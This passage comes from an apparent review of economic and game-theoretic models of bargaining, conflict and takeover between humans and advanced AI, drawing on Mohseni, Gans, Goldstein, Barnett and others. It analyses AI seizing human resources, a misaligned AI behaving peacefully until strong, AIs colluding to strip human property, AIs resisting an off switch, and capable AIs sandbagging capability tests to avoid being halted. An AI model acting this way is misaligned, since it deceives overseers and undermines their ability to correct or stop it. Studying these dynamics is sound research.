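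Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade if each keeps what it owns. It doesn't rule out theft, because an all-powerful AI doesn't have to let people keep their land. In the tax-or-steal condition, s is the AI's income after the theft, so it includes whatever the AI can earn from stolen land and machines.

| AI's income per period after a theft (s) | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes |
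|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 or more | none below 1 |

The threat that people will produce less only works while their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they live on. Olson makes the related point that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because a captive couldn't produce enough to justify guarding him.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal but might still harm them, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would offer more if the harm were greater. But they could not pay an AI that wants nothing they have.

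### An AI that cannot control its own agents

In all these games except the first, the AI is already too strong to punish. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) asks whether a superintelligent paperclip maker would choose to become that strong. He starts from the "jungle economy" of the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. In that economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources ends up with all the resources.

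However, the AI begins with no power and has to spend resources to gain it. If each increase in power brings in more resources than the AI spent on it, the AI can rob the weakest people first, use what it takes to become strong enough to rob the next weakest, and continue until it has everything.

Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in accumulating power. The paperclip maker then has the same problem with its creation that humans have with the paperclip maker. The new AI would have a different goal, become stronger than its creator and use every resource to gain more power. The paperclip maker would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the new AI on.

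In Gans's model, a paperclip-making AI wouldn't create a power-seeking AI, because that AI could take its resources. It would still create AIs that do research, since they have no power to do so. The research AIs wouldn't create a power-seeking AI either, because it could take their resources too. The paperclip maker therefore stays weak and has to get its resources by trade, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make people worse off.

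This restraint depends on the paperclip maker being sure it would lose control. Suppose it could make 10 million paperclips through trade. With the help of a new, power-seeking AI, it would make a billion if that AI remained loyal and none if that AI turned on it. A paperclip maker that cared only about the average number of paperclips would take the risk if it saw more than a 1 percent chance of loyalty.

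Gans thinks a superintelligence would struggle to program a new AI to hand over what it seized, because that AI could never be certain that its job was finished and would keep gathering power in case it needed more. Thompson assumes instead that a superintelligence can control any agents it creates, and calls this the harder case.

Gans's other assumption, that an AI can't gain power by improving itself directly, is just as important. An AI that could do so while keeping its original goal wouldn't create a rival by growing more powerful, and it would again take everything if gaining power yielded more resources than it used. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether such an AI is possible.

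## Bargaining when the AI stops needing humans

Thompson's autocratic AI spares people only while their work is worth more to it than the land and energy they use. Mohseni models what happens as AI stops needing that work. The AI in his model can have any level of capability, up to superintelligence, and can care about people fully, partly or not at all. Mohseni asks when a peaceful deal leaves people better off than they were before AI, whereas earlier models of bargaining between humans and AI mostly compare peace with war.

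### How a peaceful deal can leave people worse off

In the Nash solution from the first section, the two sides have equal bargaining power. The asymmetric version adds a number p between 0 and 1 for the AI's bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. The two sides settle on the division that maximises

(humans' gain)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain)^p,

where each side's gain is what it gets beyond its disagreement point. If they are dividing plain units of value, the AI takes a fraction p of the surplus.

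In the first section's example, humans and the AI had 10 units to divide and a baseline of 4 for humans and 2 for the AI. If a breakdown returns them to this baseline, an AI with p = 0.8 takes 3.2 of the surplus of 4. Humans get 4.8, which is more than their baseline even though the AI is a much stronger negotiator. If a breakdown would instead leave humans with 0 and the AI with 4, the same AI takes 4.8 of the surplus of 6, and humans get only 1.2, even though the deal is peaceful and wastes nothing.

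An AI's bargaining power can therefore push humans below their baseline only if their disagreement point is also below it. This can happen because the AI still affects people who refuse to deal with it. A farmer who turns down its offer still faces rents that the AI's demand for land has driven up.

### The model's parameters

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. A share h gives humans a payoff of 1 − e^(−sh), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI raises s, so humans can match that baseline with a smaller share, x = 1/s. This share is a third if AI triples human productivity and a tenth if AI raises it tenfold.

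The AI uses its own share to make progress toward its goal. It is fully productive only if humans get at least a share m, the minimum needed to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure.

| Parameter | What it means |
|---|---|
| Capability, κ | How much the AI produces toward its goal per unit of resources |
| Independence, θ | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help, from 0 to 1 |
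| Alignment, α | The weight the AI gives to the humans' payoff, from 0 to 1, with the rest on its own goal |
| Bargaining power, p | How strongly the division favours the AI, between 0 and 1 |
| Humans' cost of conflict, δ | The fraction of their baseline payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| AI's cost of conflict, γ | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |

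Mohseni calls a relationship an exchange mutualism if both sides would end up above their baselines even when the AI gives no weight to people (α = 0). He calls it a care mutualism if both sides end up above their baselines only because the AI gives people some weight.

He assumes without proof that θ, δ and p rise with capability and that γ falls. The AI would stop depending on people if AI could do all human work and robots could build and run the supply chain for computing. He allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing and prevent this.

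### What an AI that doesn't care will pay

If α = 0, the AI gives people resources only in return for what they contribute. With their help it produces κ(1 − h), provided that h is at least m. Without them it could use all the resources but would produce only κθ. It gains from a deal when κ(1 − h) is greater than κθ, so when h is less than 1 − θ. Humans gain when h is greater than x. A share that benefits both sides exists only if

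θ < 1 − max(m, x),

where max(m, x) is the larger of the share that sustains human work and the share that restores the human baseline.

Capability cancels out of this condition because it multiplies what the AI produces with people and without them by the same factor. The deciding quantity is 1 − θ, the fraction of the AI's output that depends on people, because this is also the largest share the AI will give them. If m is small, mutual gain is possible until θ reaches 0.67 when AI triples human productivity, and until θ reaches 0.9 when AI increases it tenfold. At θ = 1, no mutually beneficial deal exists because every unit left to humans is a loss to the AI.

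Biology has examples of partners that disappeared once they were no longer needed. Mohseni mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a biochemical pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary.

Even when both sides could gain, they may agree on a division that leaves humans worse off. The table below shows the bargain for θ = 0.5, s = 3, m = 0.05 and δ = 0.5. A share of 0.4 would benefit both sides here, and the humans' baseline payoff is 0.632.

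| AI's bargaining power, p | Humans' share | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

As p approaches 1, the humans' payoff falls to the larger of their disagreement payoff (0.32 here) and the payoff from the smallest share that keeps them working (0.14). On an illustrative path where θ, δ and p all rise, Mohseni finds that exchange mutualism ends when θ is about 0.34, although mutual gain remains possible until θ reaches 0.67. He also tried 16,384 combinations of parameters. Mutual gain without alignment was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but bargaining produced it in only 36.8 percent. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and aren't probabilities.

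Mohseni proves that raising θ, δ or p never increases the humans' share, and so never reduces the alignment they need from the AI. Starting from the middle row of the table, raising θ to 0.6 lowers the humans' payoff from 0.58 to 0.53, because the AI loses less by doing without them. Raising δ to 0.8 instead of raising θ lowers the payoff to 0.51, because humans have more to fear from a breakdown.

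Competition among AIs can help humans to a limited extent. If several AIs bid to work with the same people, the share of resources offered in the winning bid rises to 1 − θ. In the example, humans would get half the resources and a payoff of 0.78. At θ = 0.9, they would get only a tenth of the resources and a payoff of 0.26. Copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, might not bid against each other.

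Humans also have leverage if they can destroy some of the AI's output. Once the AI no longer needs them, it will leave them above their baseline share, x, only if the fraction of its output they can destroy, γ, is greater than x. Suppose x is 0.1 and humans can destroy 20 of the 100 units the AI could produce, so γ is 0.2. The AI would rather leave humans a share of 0.15 and produce 85 units than fight and end up with 80. This isn't mutualism, because the AI would produce 100 units if there were no humans. If the AI's capability grows tenfold and humans can still destroy only 20 units, γ falls to 0.02 and they can no longer protect their baseline.

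### How much the AI would have to care

Once θ = 1 and conflict costs the AI nothing, it will give people resources only if it cares about their payoff. Leaving them a share h costs it κh in output, to which it gives a weight of 1 − α. It values what they gain with a weight of α. Leaving them this share is worthwhile when

α(1 − e^(−sh)) > (1 − α)κh.

For humans to be better off than before AI, h has to be greater than x. Each further unit of resources adds less to their payoff than the one before, so the condition is easiest to meet when h is just above x and their payoff is just above 0.632. Substituting these values and solving for α gives

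α > κx/(κx + 0.632).

This follows from the definition of mutualism alone, so it holds however the two sides bargain. The next table compares an AI that has raised human productivity tenfold, so that x = 0.1, with one that keeps raising human productivity as fast as its own capability grows.

| Capability, κ | Alignment needed if x stays at 0.1 | Alignment needed if human productivity grows as fast as κ |
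|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

In the last column, x falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, so κx stays at 1. The table gives lower bounds on the alignment required. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the required alignment is 0.73, 0.96 and 0.996 in the middle column and 0.73 throughout the last one.

The individual numbers in the table mean little because α depends on the units for the two payoffs. Counting the AI's output in hundreds would reduce a capability of 100 to 1 and the required value of 0.94 to 0.14, without changing the AI's behavior. The trend is meaningful, though, because the middle column approaches 1 for any fixed choice of units.

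That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI grows more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources rises without limit relative to what that unit is worth to people at their baseline. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might fit the premise, but one that wants to maintain a single observatory would not.

Mohseni supports part of the premise with the familiar argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. He assumes the other part, that the value of those resources to the AI keeps rising with its capability. In his simulations, when θ, δ and p were all high, the median required alignment was 0.984 if the value of the AI's goal grew with capability and 0.511 if it did not. The choice of bargaining rule mattered much less. For θ above 0.8, the median requirement was between 0.96 and 0.98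 under Nash's solution and both alternatives he tried.

The last column of the table shows the other way out, in which technology keeps reducing the resources needed to support people. Mohseni doubts that this can go on indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce these needs only so far. An open-ended goal has no such limit. This is a plausible reason to expect κ to outgrow s eventually, but it doesn't show how capable the AI would be by then.

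### Could comparative advantage keep people needed?

Many economists would question whether θ ever reaches 1. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs.

In Smith's example, an amount of computing power he calls a gigaflop can do an hour of medical work worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. The same gigaflop could do electrical engineering worth $2,000. One fifth of a gigaflop could replace the human doctor, but it would produce $400 worth of engineering and only $200 worth of medicine, so the human keeps the job.

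The argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people, and Smith thinks computing power is such a limit. He thinks more computing power wouldn't change the result, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. He suggests that in a society with an income of $10 million per person, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Salib and Goldstein adopt this reasoning. They expect humans and AIs to have something to trade for much longer than most people assume, but say this is not guaranteed.

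Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages might change as AI automates more work. Automation at first raises wages by making the economy more productive, then lowers them as machines displace workers. If there is an upper limit to how complex human tasks are, AI eventually automates all of them and wages collapse, however much people save. They consider scenarios in which full automation takes 20 years and 5 years, and find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output.

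After the collapse, labour and computing power earn equal returns, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Restrepo similarly finds that wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker. In Smith's example, if computing became so plentiful that a gigaflop cost $50, the fifth of a gigaflop that could replace the doctor would cost $10, and no patient would pay the doctor more than that. Smith reads Korinek and Suh's result as a large but partial collapse, in which people would lose the premium they earn for skills that machines lack, but their labour would still have value. Both readings are consistent with the model; they differ on how much a unit of computing will be worth.

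Critics of the comparative-advantage argument think it leaves out what workers most need to know, which is how much they would earn. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of their current wages. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world with strong AI.

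Mohseni's reply makes the first of these criticisms precise. Comparative advantage implies that people add something to what the AI can do, so θ is below 1. For people to be as well off as before AI, what they add must also exceed the share they need, so 1 − θ must be greater than x. Suppose θ is 0.98, κ is 100 and x is 0.1. The AI produces 98 alone. If people will work for a hundredth of the resources, it produces 99 with them, so it gains from trade. But people's payoff is only about 0.10, compared with 0.632 before AI. Even the largest share the AI would agree to give them, 0.02, raises their payoff to only 0.18.

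People could still reach their baseline through the growth Smith describes. If AI had raised human productivity a hundredfold, people would need only a hundredth of the resources to restore their baseline, and an AI that gained 2 percent from their work would still gain after providing them. The outcome depends on whether the share people need shrinks faster than the value of what they add. Mohseni's condition doesn't settle this, but it does show why some remaining gain from trade isn't enough. His reply doesn't require the AI to have insatiable goals, because the condition doesn't depend on capability.

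Smith names competition for resources as a serious exception. The number of horses fell sharply after motor vehicles arrived, even though horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, because keeping them took urban land and human effort that had more profitable uses. People and AI both need energy, and if energy were the only limit on computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. Smith expects governments to prevent this, and when he republished the essay two years later he called for some kind of limit on data centres.

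Smith also thinks this may never happen, because chip factories are another bottleneck. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of building one doubles every four years. This is a good reason to doubt that energy will soon be the only constraint, but a superintelligence might find cheaper ways to make chips. Smith's argument also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI might demand ownership of itself. An AI with α = 0 that bargains for itself would already have made that demand.

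### Would the AI have any reason to harm people?

An AI that gains nothing from people might leave them alone. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier for AIs but also less useful. He compares humans in such a future to hunter-gatherers today, who almost never obstruct anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them would have a reason to oppose them.

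Wild animals are a less comforting comparison, since people destroy their habitats without meaning to harm them. Barnett gives three reasons to expect better treatment for humans. Humans can negotiate, plan and keep agreements. They might also enhance themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. And AIs might adopt norms that protect less capable agents, because each AI could one day be much less capable than its successors. Even if AIs extorted something from people, he thinks people would be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He would consider a comfortable retirement a good enough outcome.

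Growth makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. If AI raised human productivity tenfold but left people with a twentieth of the resources, they would produce half as much as before, and their payoff would be 0.39.

Mohseni agrees with much of Barnett's case. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, δ is 0 and people keep their pre-AI baseline, although the mutualism still ends once the AI neither needs people nor cares about them. People fall below that baseline only if δ is above 0, which requires the AI to want their land, energy or materials. An AI with insatiable goals would want them, so this part of Mohseni's reply does depend on the premise of insatiable goals.

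Mohseni accepts that growth reduces the share of resources needed to support people, but he replies that this gives an AI that ignores their welfare no reason to support them. With θ = 1 and γ = 0, the AI loses some output on every unit of resources it leaves them. His reply requires only that the AI can always put a little more to use, which is weaker than the premise that its use for resources grows without limit relative to what they are worth to people. An AI that had no further use for resources would lose nothing by leaving people alone.

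Some alignment may be necessary even then if people also value being able to correct the AI. Suppose that c is the weight people give to control, ρ is the chance that they use it to correct the AI, and g is how far the AI has achieved a goal with an upper limit of 1. Keeping people in control costs the AI ρg, and is worth c to them. If no increase in consumption could make up for losing all control, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people can stay above their baseline only if

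α ≥ ρg/(ρg + c).

With c = 0.5 and g = 1, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.29 if ρ is 0.2, and 0.64 if ρ is 0.9. This bound applies even if the AI's goals can be satisfied, and it doesn't rise as the AI becomes more capable. But it rises as oversight becomes more effective, because an AI with a goal of its own has more to lose from being corrected. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for people who would be content with a good income and no say in what the AI does.

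### Law without shared values

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, thinks people should worry less about what AIs want. Someone choosing a country to retire in would look for low prices and secure property rather than residents who share their values. Similarly, he argues, people who no longer have useful skills could live on what they own, as long as AIs respect property. He adds the important condition that the AIs use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In a vast and rich economy, even a modest retirement income could then buy a comfortable life.

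AIs would have a selfish reason to leave people alone if seizing human property would undermine every AI's claim to its own. If the resulting disputes would reduce AIs' output by 2 percent, then γ is 0.02 even though people can't punish anyone. An AI that no longer needed people would still let them keep up to 2 percent of all resources, which would restore their baseline if AI had made those resources more than fifty times as productive. The loss from these disputes would grow with the AI economy, unlike a fixed loss imposed by humans, so γ would not have to shrink as AI became more capable.

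Mohseni replies that law can protect people only while their usefulness to AIs and what AIs would lose by breaking the law add up to more than the share people need. Once the total falls below that share, someone has to enforce the law against AIs that would gain by breaking it. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If AIs are instead held back by a built-in constraint, that constraint is a form of alignment. The weak point in this reply is its claim about the enforcing AI, which might protect human property out of self-interest, as Hanson's argument suggests.

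Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett in the comments on his post, argues that this self-interest could fail to protect people. AIs that don't care about people would all gain by agreeing to divide human property among themselves, and very capable AIs should be able to coordinate on this. They could deny people the law's protection while keeping it for one another. Byrnes also doubts that norms alone would stop them. In his view, norms are stable among people because nearly everyone wants to follow them and will punish the few who don't, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. If the police and judges had no such motive either, only force would keep the rules in place.

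Negotiating with the AIs instead of fighting them might not help people much. Byrnes points out that a deal can be better than war for both sides and still be terrible for one of them. The less the AIs stood to lose from a war, the worse their offers would get, until the deal might be that humans die painlessly if they don't resist. Barnett answers that conflict depends on institutions, and that people with very different values often live together peacefully under good ones. But human institutions developed among people of roughly similar strength who needed one another, and neither condition holds in the case that worries Mohseni most.

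Mohseni reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subservient however intelligent it becomes, because humans will set its goals. Such an AI would have no interests of its own to bargain for, but its owners would, and they may need other people's work as little as an independent AI would. Mohseni applies the same model to these owners, with α as the weight they give to everyone else.

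## Rising AI power, hidden capability and promises that must hold later

In Mohseni's bargain, humans and the AI divide resources at one level of AI capability. If the AI is still becoming more powerful, people also have to consider whether it will keep the deal once it is stronger. They may prefer to attack it or stop its development while they still can.

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some peaceful deal that both prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fail to reach such deals, and researchers have since asked the same about humans and AI. Their models cover an AI with its own goals that people still have some chance of defeating or stopping.

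### Why two sides that prefer peace may still fight

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100 and either can start a war. Each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, and fighting costs each side $20. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

In general, suppose the first side would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂, measured as fractions of what they are dividing. Both prefer peace if the first side's share is between

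p − c₁ and p + c₂.

These deals make up the bargaining range. Unequal strength moves the range but doesn't remove it, as in Salib and Goldstein's example of an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning a war.

Some prizes, such as sole control of a weapon, can't be divided. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the two sides could still avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing to a lottery with the same odds as the war. But the loser might not accept the result. Powell therefore argues that rational sides fight either because they have different information or because they can't commit to keeping a deal.

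If each side in Fearon's example is certain it would win, each values war at $80 and no split satisfies both. Milder optimism can also prevent a deal. If each side puts its chance of winning at 75 percent, each wants at least $55, so they can't agree. At 65 percent, each wants at least $45, and a deal is still possible.

Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side can gain by lying. Suppose an AI has either a 30 percent or a 70 percent chance of winning, and only the AI knows which. With the same $100 at stake and the same war cost of $20 for each side, a weak AI would accept $10 and a strong one would hold out for $50. If humans offer $50, they avoid war and keep $50 whichever type they face. If they offer $10, they keep $90 when the AI is weak, but when it is strong they get a war worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = $10 to them.

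If humans think there is a 30 percent chance that the AI is strong, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = $66 to them. They make it and accept a 30 percent risk of war. A strong AI can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak AI would make the same announcement to get $50.

Powell thinks private information explains how some wars start but not why they last. Opponents learn about each other's strength as they fight, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Better information can even lead to war. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, which it was unwilling to concede.

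### When one side is gaining power

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know each other's strength exactly. Suppose humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide now and another later, and value both equally. They can fight in either period, and the winner takes all the resources from then on. Humans would win with probability 0.7 now but only 0.1 later, and fighting reduces their payoff by 0.1.

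Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to humans. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most the whole first unit now. In the second period, war would be worth only 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0 to them, so an AI that sets the terms would not need to offer them anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.0 to humans, which is less than 1.3, so they attack.

Both sides could have done better without a war. If the AI also loses 0.1 by fighting, it expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the war. It would rather give humans the first unit and 0.4 of the second, leaving it with 0.6 and humans with 1.4. But once humans have passed up their best chance to fight, the AI has no reason to hand over the 0.4.

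The result depends on how far the humans' chance of winning falls.

| Humans' chance of winning later | Value of peace to humans | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

These figures assume that the AI sets the terms in the second period. Even if humans set them, the AI would not accept less than it could get by fighting, which is 0.8 if it has a 90 percent chance of winning and fighting brings a loss of 0.1. Humans could then get at most 0.2 later, so peace would be worth at most 1.2 to them, and they would still attack.

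Powell shows that the speed of the change matters as well as its size. In his model, the two sides divide resources in every period without end. If they are patient enough, war is certain when

(drop in the chance of winning in one period) × (fraction of resources that survives a war) > (fraction that war destroys).

If war destroys 20 percent of resources, a drop of more than 0.25 in one period is enough to rule out a peaceful settlement. A fall from 0.7 to 0.1 in a single period is far above this limit. If the same fall is spread over six periods, each drop is only 0.1, so a peaceful settlement remains possible throughout.

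#### Peaceful decline and sudden jumps

A slow shift in power can still end badly for the weaker side. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two rivals bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. Each concession leads to another demand, but Fearon proves that the two never fight if small concessions bring only small changes in power.

Suppose an AI starts with half of all resources, makes a new demand each period, and would win a war with probability equal to its current share. The humans' discount factor is 0.9, and a war would cost them the equivalent of owning everything for two periods. The AI can then demand another 2 percent of all resources each period, because fighting would never leave humans better off than giving in. After 15 periods it owns 80 percent. Humans' expected gain from war then only equals its cost, so the AI can demand the rest, and humans lose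 everything without a war.

Bargaining is more likely to fail if a single concession shifts power sharply, as when two states dispute a mountain pass. Powell finds that if war destroys 20 percent of resources, the shift has to be about 0.25 to make war certain.

A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem, because a side that waits risks being attacked first. Suppose whichever side strikes first has a 65 percent chance of winning, and war destroys 20 percent of resources and leaves the rest to the winner. Striking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the total to either side, and no division can give both sides that much. With a 60 percent chance of winning, striking first would be worth only 0.48, and an equal split would prevent war.

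Humans might also attack because keeping the peace is too expensive. Suppose they hold 60 percent of resources but spend a quarter of that on defences against the AI, which leaves them 45 percent to use. If they have a 70 percent chance of winning a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources, fighting gives them an expected 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent, so they would attack even though their defences work. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

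In the two-period example, the declining side starts the war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will stay peaceful so that they can keep growing. But they cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that went to war anyway. If the models are right about AI, a misaligned AI that is gaining power has good reason to behave peacefully for now, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it will do later.

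### Are humans and AI more likely to fight than two states are?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote the proposal to give AIs legal rights, thinks both causes of war are especially likely between AIs and humans. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He excludes far stronger AIs because models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side can win with almost no effort or losses, as when a person steps on an anthill.

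#### Disagreement about who would win

Goldstein gives many reasons why an AI's chance of winning a war against humans would be hard to estimate. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of military victory. A war might be fought over data and networks, and biological weapons might do nothing to an AI. Humans and AIs have never fought, so there is no record to learn from. People also understand little about how AI systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave unpredictably in new situations.

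However, two sides can still reach a deal when the outcome is hard to predict if, for example, each puts its chances at 50 percent, even if neither has much confidence in that estimate. Goldstein accepts this but gives reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree about their chances. They may analyse evidence differently, people may be overconfident because they see AIs as just tools, and each side may bluff.

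The point about analysing evidence differently fits poorly with Goldstein's assumption that both sides mostly act rationally. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate, so if they disagree despite having the same information, at least one of them is reasoning imperfectly. That could easily happen between people and AIs, but it would be a different explanation of war, and better reasoning on both sides could prevent it.

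Bluffing is a stronger reason, though it requires one side to know something the other doesn't. An AI may not have this advantage if its developers can trust the results of their tests, because they can test copies of it in ways that no state can test a rival's army.

#### Rapid growth and disputes over control

The case for a commitment problem is stronger, because it doesn't require either side to make a mistake. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow as developers use more data and computing power. He also expects AIs to speed up this growth by improving other AIs, and some abilities to appear suddenly. In Powell's model, fast growth and sudden jumps make bargaining fail. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before a rival could gain power. He adds that the rising side may foresee such an attack and strike first.

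Some disputes between humans and AIs would be about power itself. An AI might want the right to improve itself, while people might want an off switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power to the AI. But in Powell's and Fearon's models, small shifts don't have to cause war. A limited right could therefore work as a compromise if it kept each increase in the AI's power small. A series of such compromises could still lead to the peaceful decline described above.

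#### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also uses an assurance game to model whether the two sides could limit a war once it had begun. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

People often solve such problems with what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, limits so obvious that each side expects the other to respect them. Coastlines and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons have served as such limits. Schelling thought they work best when they apply to both sides. An army may spare enemy civilians partly to protect its own. But an AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

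An AI trained on human writing would at least know which lines people find obvious, and it would also have buildings and equipment to lose. Goldstein himself suggests publishing a price list that matches each human city with a cluster of AI computers, an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard's proposals for the nuclear age. If people have that kind of leverage, they could partly solve the lack of natural focal points in advance.

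### Stopping development instead of fighting

People might be able to halt AI development without attacking anything. Mohseni's two-period model includes this option after the first period, and halting keeps the existing deal and its payoffs in place. If people don't halt, the AI becomes more capable and the two sides bargain again, with the AI in a stronger position. The model allows the AI to care about people to any degree, as long as that degree is the same in both periods.

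Suppose humans and the AI each get 4 under today's deal. A more capable AI could produce 100, but it would no longer need humans and would give them only 2, so humans halt its development. Both sides would gain if development continued and the AI gave humans 10. The AI would promise this now, but once humans could no longer stop it, it would do better by giving them only 2.

Mohseni proves that if the AI can bind itself to a later share, humans halt only when no later division would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Without such a promise, humans halt whenever they expect the new deal to be worse for them than the old one. If they would halt at some level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level where the two sides could still reach a deal.

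More alignment can make this problem worse before it makes it better. In a computed example, Mohseni raises the AI's capability from 2 to 100 and varies how independent it becomes and how much bargaining power it gains.

| Weight the AI gives to people's payoff | Cases in which humans halt although both sides could gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 percent |
| 0.8 | 86 percent |
| 0.99 | 43 percent |
| 0.998 or more | none |

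An AI with a weight of 0.8 already gives people all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose from a transition. Once it can produce fifty times as much toward its own goal with each unit of resources, it gives people less, even though it cares about them as much as before. The figures again depend on Mohseni's choice of cases and units, but the example shows that people could have good reason to stop a fairly well-aligned AI from becoming more powerful, even though both sides would gain if the AI could keep a promise.

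Halting also has to be possible. The model represents humanity as a single decision-maker and assumes that a halt would last, but in practice one company or country could continue after the others stopped.

### AIs that hide what they can do

People need to know how capable the AI is to halt it in time. Mohseni models a test in which a highly capable AI can pretend to be weak, often called sandbagging. Humans see the test result but not whether the AI is aligned. They then either halt the AI, which gives everyone a payoff of 0, or let it continue.

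Suppose one AI in five is highly capable and half of all AIs are misaligned, regardless of capability. Letting a weak AI continue is worth 2 to humans. Letting a capable one continue is worth 10 if it is aligned and −20 if it is misaligned, or −5 on average. Humans would therefore halt any AI they knew to be capable. An AI gets 10 from continuing. Hiding its capability lowers its payoff by 1, and the test detects this 40 percent of the time.

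A capable AI that reveals its ability gets 0, because humans halt it. If it hides, it expects at least 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Every capable AI therefore hides, whether or not it is aligned. An aligned AI has an extra reason to hide, because it also values the good it could do for people. Catching an AI hiding shows that it is capable, but gives no evidence that it is misaligned.

Humans let an AI continue when it appears weak, because most AIs that appear weak are weak. This policy is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.0 to them on average, compared with 1.6 if every AI were honest. If highly capable AIs made up more than 40 percent of all AIs in this example, humans would do better to halt even an AI that appeared weak.

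This is the reverse of the bluff in the earlier bargaining example, where a weak AI claimed to be strong. An AI's incentive to misrepresent its power depends on how people respond to strong AIs. A weak AI has reason to exaggerate its power if people make concessions to strong ones, while a strong AI has reason to hide its power if people would halt it.

Mohseni notes that researchers can already make language models underperform deliberately on capability tests. This shows that language models can do so, but not that they would choose to for the reason in the game-theoretic model. The game-theoretic model also assumes that each AI knows whether it is aligned. If a capable AI cared only about people's payoff and thought it had an even chance of being misaligned, it would expect people to lose 5 on average if it continued, so it would reveal its ability and let them halt it. The same uncertainty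 leads an AI to defer in the off-switch game.

### Making later promises worth keeping

Promises are easiest to secure before the AI becomes much stronger. Mohseni recommends that people set up any device for committing the AI to future terms while they can still halt its development. If they wait, the AI will use its greater bargaining power to get terms that favor it more. The device must also keep working if the AI later becomes able to outthink whoever enforces it.

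Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AIs can improve other AIs. A selfish AI might agree to this. In the two-period example, the AI gets 0.5 if humans attack. If a limit kept the humans' later chance of winning at 0.4, the AI could give them the first unit and 0.3 of the second. Humans would get 1.3, the same as from attacking, and the AI would keep 0.7. Even if the AI had to give humans slightly more so that they clearly preferred peace, it would still prefer slower growth to war.

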